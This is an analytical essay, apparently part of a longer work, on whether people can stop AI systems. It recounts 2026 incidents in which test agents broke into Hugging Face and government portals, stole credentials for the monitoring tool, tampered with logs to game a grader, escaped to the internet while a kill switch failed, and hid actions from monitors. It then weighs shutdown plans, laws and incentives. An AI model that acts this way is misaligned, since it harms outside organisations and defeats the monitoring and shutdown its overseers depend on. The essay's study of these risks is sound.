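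Cruise had kept part of a video from its regulator. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have hidden anything, but the information did not reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

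### The weekend of the intrusion

The agents got into Hugging Face's working systems on Saturday 11 July. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared noticeboard that week and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to score well on their test and thought Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

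Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a post by Dubach on his personal website. It didn't know whose they were. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but said it didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted law enforcement.

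The response at Hugging Face is good evidence for the critics of the Godzilla scenario. The company's staff shut out hundreds of agents within about two days, without knowing who owned them or what they were trying to do. But they could protect only their own company. The tests went on at OpenAI for another six days, and an outsider who wanted to end them would not have known whom to call.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. Three minutes before staff began stopping the tests, one agent solved its assigned task.

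On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack, about the credentials. The same outside account had also appeared in both companies' investigations. OpenAI blocked the test altogether that day and told the public on 21 July.

Shutting down the agents took longer than ending the test. By 23 July staff reported they had stopped all work using the main research model's family, and they had locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. They then found one more version of the model, which had been handling a small amount of traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Staff took ten days from the alert to find the last copy, even though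 they were looking for it and it was inside their own company.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had stored on the server and used them to regain administrator access. Anyone who shuts down an agent therefore also has to remove what it left behind, or the next agent may be able to use whatever the first one stole.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

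In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it made the announcement. The Hugging Face incident was one reason, and another was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous hacking.

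OpenAI also changed the rule for responding to alerts. The most serious ones now go immediately to its safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas in June staff had needed a reason to stop a test. This is much closer to the trading rules than to relying on the judgement of whoever is on call, though people still have to carry it out. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

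The new arrangements failed on 20 September. A research model in training got stuck on a search task and used a configuration error to reach the internet and question a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an automatic shutdown then failed to end the run, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls the failed mechanism a kill switch. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the escape, two hours before it actually ended.

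A model that asks a chatbot for help is not much of a threat. The delay is more worrying than the escape, because it happened even though OpenAI had spent the summer preparing for this kind of event and its detection worked. The company then stopped training and running its most capable models, and said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further.

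The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They escaped in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws they had found. It also improved its shutdown systems and decided to train its most advanced models without a live internet connection. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) explains that the models now practise on stored web pages, and that Anthropic had made a similar change two weeks earlier.

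OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. It said its agents had found no way to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a way that is harder to exploit. It also warned that more capable models might find weaknesses it doesn't know about. The public learned that training had restarted three weeks after the fact, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood had described a flaw, found in a trial review earlier in the year, that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

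In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. A company can stop a model more easily before release, when no customers depend on it. OpenAI still gave up the model's potential revenue, and it had also paused training twice. This counts against the assumption that people with money at stake will never choose to stop. But OpenAI ordered each pause after an incident, and other companies were already asking questions by the time of the first.

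### Breaches that came to light later

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, the first of them in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Afterwards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its own. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on these models for several weeks. By early September it had resumed most of this training.

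Kahn reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity found dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. On 18 June, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI had known since 20 July that its agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems, so it had good reason to look for such incidents during the last 52 of those days. Until the government learned of the intrusion, it couldn't stop it or check for damage.

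By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders may find more such activity. In September the research firm Transluce AI said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when he published his article.

A simple safeguard worked in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. A software maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected malicious code written by an AI. The maintainer didn't need to know that an AI had written the code, or why. One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers would catch malicious code, especially if it looked harmless. But a reviewer who has to approve each change has a chance to act before any harm is done, which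 the Australian government did not have.

### The four conditions applied

People met the four conditions of a stop unevenly in these cases:

| Case | Noticed | Decided to act | Mechanism worked | Nothing left elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Signs in May; OpenAI's role on 20 July | Not in June; yes on 19 July | Yes | No, one copy ran until 29 July |
| Escape of 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Yes | Automatic shutdown failed; run ended later | Unclear |
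| Medicare portal | Government told after 84 days | Too late | No chance to use one | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three breaches | By July; the first was in April | Yes, by pausing tests and training | Yes, for the pauses | No, software ran on 15 systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | Yes | Yes | Not released |
| UK tests | Before accepting the code | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

The date a company disclosed a breach is only the latest date it could have noticed it. Anthropic may have known about some of its three breaches well before July.

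### Stopped every time, or noticed too late?

An optimist can point out that every known incident ended, and that people ended most of them by ordinary means. They cancelled passwords, took a server offline, blocked a test or refused some code. OpenAI's staff were able to end the tests when they decided to on 19 July, although the agents had been breaking into computers for weeks. People also got better at noticing incidents. OpenAI began to stop the tests for good 54 days after the first signs in May. In September, the monitoring system detected an escape in 15 minutes, and the whole episode lasted less than three hours.

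The comparison flatters OpenAI somewhat, because the September escape was a much smaller event in which one model asked a chatbot questions. Stopping "every known incident" is also less impressive than it sounds, because a company that had 100 incidents, noticed 60 and stopped those 60 could truthfully claim it. Nobody can count the unknown incidents, but the 84 days in the Medicare case suggest that some can stay hidden for a long time.

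Chance played a part too. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the July takeover of its server because the agents had overloaded it. Agents that sent fewer messages might have kept control for longer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored their test. Tampering for any reason can hinder investigators, who need logs to reconstruct what happened.

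Another member of the team, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". This may prove too gloomy, since OpenAI had another escape within a month. But later agents might leave fewer signs, and then people would get no warning they could use.

### What a stronger system would change

OpenAI's agents were not superintelligences, and three things made them easier to stop than a superintelligence might be. First, they ran on OpenAI's own computers, even while they were breaking into someone else's, so OpenAI could end the runs there. Second, their goal was to pass a test, and what happened to them afterwards had little bearing on that goal. OpenAI's timeline lists no attempt by the agents to prevent staff from ending the runs. Third, the agents left records from which staff could eventually work out what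 they had done.

People therefore stopped agents that, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to stay switched on. By Russell's argument, an agent with a long-term goal would have had a reason to resist. It would also have had some means of resisting. On 19 July the agents held credentials for the tool that was supposed to detect them. More than three hours after that tool had alerted the staff, the agents still had free access to the server, and for most of that time nobody was ending the tests.

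A more capable agent could presumably do whatever these agents did, so it could also work unhindered for weeks under the same supervision, and the measures that stopped these agents might not stop it. But people do change how they supervise, and OpenAI's staff had much better alarms in September than in June. Leike hoped that people would find the flaws in weak systems this way before strong ones arrived. That helps only if the next system isn't so much stronger that it gets past the repairs. The July agents got past repairs within two days of the server's return.

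The tests were less representative of everyday use because OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But developers will probably keep testing new models with some safeguards off to learn how dangerous the models are. If so, a superintelligence might first become dangerous inside the company that built it, before anyone outside knew it existed.

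## Plans to shut down AI on a large scale

OpenAI's staff took ten days to find the last copy of a model running inside their own company. Shutting down AI across many companies or countries would be a much larger job, but some well-informed people have expected it to be easy. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, asked those who feared a runaway AI, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought people would then turn the computers off.

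### Counting the checkpoints

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quotes Schmidt with approval in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He argues that every story of an AI catastrophe is a long chain of events, and that the catastrophe doesn't happen if any link fails. His example is a list of conditions that Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, drew up in 2014:

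1. People build an AI equivalent to a human.
2. The AI gains a full understanding of how it works.
3. It improves itself until it is superintelligent.
4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield considered the risk improbable, though not impossible. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he compared worrying about it to worrying about the misuse of faster-than-light travel, and feared that such worry would distract people from climate change and bioterrorism. But known physics seems to rule out faster-than-light travel, and it doesn't rule out a machine more intelligent than a person.

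Winfield's list of five conditions gives no probabilities, and the result depends on them. If each condition has a probability of 0.5, the probability that all five hold is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If each has a probability of 0.9, it is 59 per cent. A long list of conditions therefore makes a disaster improbable only if at least some of them are doubtful.

The five conditions are also not independent, so each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. The fifth condition in Winfield's list is that people fail to pull the plug on a machine that has already become superintelligent and started to take resources. A 10 per cent chance of failure is probably too high for ordinary software, but that estimate may not apply to such a machine. If the first four conditions have a probability of one half each, a 10 per cent chance of failing at the fifth makes the total risk about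 0.6 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance makes it 5.6 per cent. The two sides disagree about which figure is right, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't settle that.

The same method also weakens the argument that people could simply unplug an AI. Suppose a stop has four conditions, from noticing the danger to leaving nothing running elsewhere, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being met if the earlier ones are. The stop then has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding. People may also need to stop an AI more than once. A stop that works 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of working 100 times in a row, which matters most if people can't recover from a single failure.

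Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this way of thinking the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get terrible weapons and fail to shut it down. Each step is a chance to intervene. Pinker prefers the earliest, and his advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and his co-authors stress the AI's dependence on people for energy and chips. They expect it to protect humanity for the same reason people should protect the plants that make their oxygen.

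Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that remain once a superintelligence exists would help much. Such a system could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and keep backups in many places. It could become so entangled with power grids and banks that people would hesitate to switch it off. This list has the same gap as Russell's argument about the off switch, since a system that would benefit from backups wouldn't have any at first. While it existed only on its makers' computers, people could still use the checkpoints.

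Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. New abilities often surprise developers, and companies have a financial reason to play down the risk. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful models. No leading company joined, though some paused part of their work in 2026 after incidents of their own.

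Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Shermer is more confident that people would notice, and argues in Skeptic that warning signs will give them time to intervene. He may be right about an AI that is bad at hiding its plans, but Bostrom's AI has a reason to hide them. By 2023, Schmidt had become more worried and said that AI did pose an existential risk, though he was thinking of malicious people, not a machine that nobody could switch off.

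### What there is to switch off

Training a leading AI model requires a great deal of specialised hardware in a few large data centres, which are hard to hide and depend on an electricity supplier. Running a finished model requires far less hardware. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for every token, or piece of text, that the model learns from, while running it takes about two per weight for every token it writes.

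Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations. Finishing in 100 days would require about 1.4 × 10^18 calculations a second. One copy writing 100 tokens a second needs only about 2 × 10^13, so the training computers could run about 70,000 copies at once. Real systems are less efficient, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but training still requires far more computing power than running one copy. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a single well-equipped server.

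A government could stop the training of new models much more easily than it could eliminate every copy of an old one. Vox points out that shutting down an AI that had copied itself to every server it could reach might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

However, a few escaped copies would be less powerful than the original system. An AI that needed 70,000 copies to carry out its plans would have to find as much computing power as its makers had used to train it, and the electricity bills might expose it. A superintelligence might also need a far larger model than the one in the example. A few hidden copies would be dangerous mainly because they could wait, earn or steal more computing power, and grow again.

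### A worm that outlived its makers

The Conficker worm shows how hard it can be to remove software once it has spread. Experts first detected the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, in November 2008. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but about a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Estimates of the number of infected machines that month range from almost 9 million to 15 million.

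*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the response to the Conficker worm. Each day, infected machines generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creators could regain control by registering just one of these addresses, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. Microsoft, internet registries, antivirus companies and academics formed a working group to do this.

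They mostly succeeded, but they made small errors on two occasions in March 2009, which let the worm's authors install a new version on some of the machines. This version generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. In April the authors began using the worm to sell fake antivirus software, and nearly a million people bought it.

The working group still cut most of the network off from its creators, who eventually abandoned it. Removing the worm went much worse. Conficker disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and blocked the websites where people might have looked for help. Six years after the defenders neutralised it, nearly a million machines were still infected.

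Asghari and colleagues compared the clean-up of Conficker in 62 countries. A few had national centres that told people about infections and helped to remove them, but the centres had no visible effect on how fast the clean-up went. People seemed to get rid of Conficker even more slowly than they replaced computers that ran Windows XP. Some internet providers may have thought that a worm that nobody controlled was not worth the trouble. But the infected machines remained open to other criminals, and some also carried a newer piece of malware. An estimate for 2019 still put infections at about half a million.

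People would presumably work harder to remove an AI that was trying to kill them. They can also do better when they use legal powers. In 2011 the FBI got a court's permission to delete another malicious program, Coreflood, from infected computers if their owners agreed in writing. The operation cut infections by 90 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent worldwide. Leaving even a tenth of the infections might be too many if the program were an AI that could copy itself again.

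A large AI model would be easier to find than Conficker, because it would need much rarer machines, while Conficker could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. But Conficker depended on its authors for new instructions, so defenders could make it nearly harmless without removing it. A copy of a capable AI could decide for itself what to do next, so cutting it off from the other copies would not disarm it.

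### RAND's last resorts

If a dangerous AI had already spread across the world, governments might consider far more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He chose measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI that threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintenance.

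The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the earth, each producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. A metal building without windows reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so data centres might survive while the power grid that people depend on failed. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

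Shutting down the internet would leave the AI's copies running but make it harder for them to spread and work together. Vermeer thinks the most practical target is the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. A clever AI could also bypass the directory by using the numerical addresses directly.

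A government could also try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Cutting the physical connections would be even harder, because the world has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes. People would also lose payments, traffic control and much of their ability to organise the clean-up.

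Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other programs. Programs he calls digital vermin would copy themselves as fast as they could and use up the computing power the AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the AI's copies and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the AI it was hunting would have to steal computing power wherever it could. Using one AI against another in this way is a Godzilla strategy in the AI safety researchers' sense, but a hunter with enough independence to win might also escape its makers' control.

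Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He thinks specialised programs have a somewhat better chance than the others, though they are still speculative. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his study doesn't show that these would fail. He says authorities would probably prefer such measures if they knew where the AI was. He considers what people could still do after missing every earlier chance to stop an AI, when it no longer needs anyone to repair its machines.

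Officials cannot carry out even a workable shutdown plan until they know whose computers to shut down, and finding out could take days. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The participants wanted very different, sometimes incompatible, responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also said that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an AI which had spread as far as the one in the exercise might be nearly impossible to deal with.

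People could also protect whatever the AI might attack, which is close to what Sotos recommended. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic view, from a RAND paper, that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Such safeguards would have to cover every important target, because the AI could look for any they missed.

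### Shutdown in the law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the Act still doesn't address the danger of a system escaping human control, and they consider the practical value of such stop mechanisms debatable.

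One reason for doubt is that the Act mostly classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, such as sorting job applications, rather than their capability. An employer could press the button on its recruitment software while the same underlying model kept running for thousands of other customers. The duty is also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

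California came close to a broader rule with a bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly stop the training and shut down every copy or modified version under its control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

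The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies under their control. This limit was fair to developers, who can't switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded or stolen, but it left out the copies that are hardest to stop. The bill also told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law that California passed a year later, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build a shutdown mechanism.

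RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a survey in early 2025 in which 24 American specialists judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The specialists had limited optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical as the survey went on. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

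Keep the Future Human, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes an international limit on the number of calculations used to train an AI model. The United States would first forbid companies to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. A new agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear materials, would supervise the limit and could lower it if better methods made smaller models more dangerous. Countries that stayed out would have trouble buying the best chips.

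Aguirre's plan includes a hardware rule under which any tightly linked cluster of chips capable of 10^18 calculations a second would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep working. An ordinary off switch requires people to notice a danger and act, so the system keeps running while they are undecided. Under Aguirre's rule, the cluster would stop unless somebody renewed its permission.

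The threshold is low enough to prevent forbidden training, since a cluster just below it would take almost 32 years to reach the limit of 10^27 calculations. But it is about 50,000 times higher than the computing power needed to run one copy of the model with 100 billion weights. The rule would therefore prevent new training and large fleets of agents, but not a few copies hidden on ordinary servers. The supervisor would also be a new target for attackers, who could take it over to shut down much of the world's AI or keep a dangerous cluster running.

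Aguirre also wants the most capable permitted systems to have "a non-removable killswitch". Such a switch would be easier to require by law than to build, because a superintelligence might find a way around a switch it couldn't remove. He hopes engineers will be able to prove mathematically that people can shut a system down, though such proofs so far cover only simple properties of quite short programs.

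### Reasons to leave it on

These powers are useless if the people who hold them don't want to use them. The simplest reason not to would be dependence on the AI. Suppose officials think an AI might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and switching it off would cost $10 billion. If they want only to minimise the expected cost, they should switch it off once the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the AI so heavily that a shutdown would cost $100 billion, the officials should wait until the chance is above 10 per cent. The more people depend on an AI, the stronger the evidence they need before shutting it down, and they may never get that evidence if the AI can hide its behaviour.

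Dependence on AI is partly a matter of choice, however. A hospital can keep an older program as a backup and practise working without the new one, just as it keeps a generator for power cuts. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that this kind of resilience should be a central part of a competitive national AI strategy. If he is right, a country can use AI widely and still be able to switch it off. But backup systems cost money every year, so a company without them will look more efficient than its rivals as long as no backup is needed.

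Rivalry creates a similar problem between countries. Each may want everyone to stop but prefer to continue if the others continue. Druzin and colleagues say that powerful Chinese models such as DeepSeek's have intensified the race with the United States. Aguirre allows for this by letting the United States lift its pause if other countries refuse to join. This makes it less risky to pause first, but one determined country could undo the whole arrangement. The best reason for hope is that very few factories make the most advanced chips, so a small number of governments could slow everyone else down if they first agreed among themselves.

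Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself without its citizens' labour, and strikes would no longer be a threat. Companies that had replaced their staff with AI could use their wealth to win favourable laws, which would make it easier to replace more workers. It might still be possible to shut AI down, but the people who wanted to do so would have little influence over those who controlled the switch.

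A good reply is that people can have power without working. Pensioners vote and own property, and politicians are careful not to offend them. People could also use their own AI systems to find out what was happening and organise against it. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their influence is only weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone works. The slow pace gives people many chances to object, but there may never be a moment when stopping seems urgent.

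In *Control Inversion*, written after *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". A government that won the race to build them would then gain nothing, because it would hand its power to the machines. If leaders believed this, each would have a selfish reason to stop, whatever their rivals did.

Systems short of superintelligence still give their owners power, for instance by finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers. A government might therefore accept Aguirre's argument and still want the strongest system it could control. Nobody knows how powerful a system can become before it can't be controlled, and a government that stopped well short of that point would have to trust its rivals to do the same.
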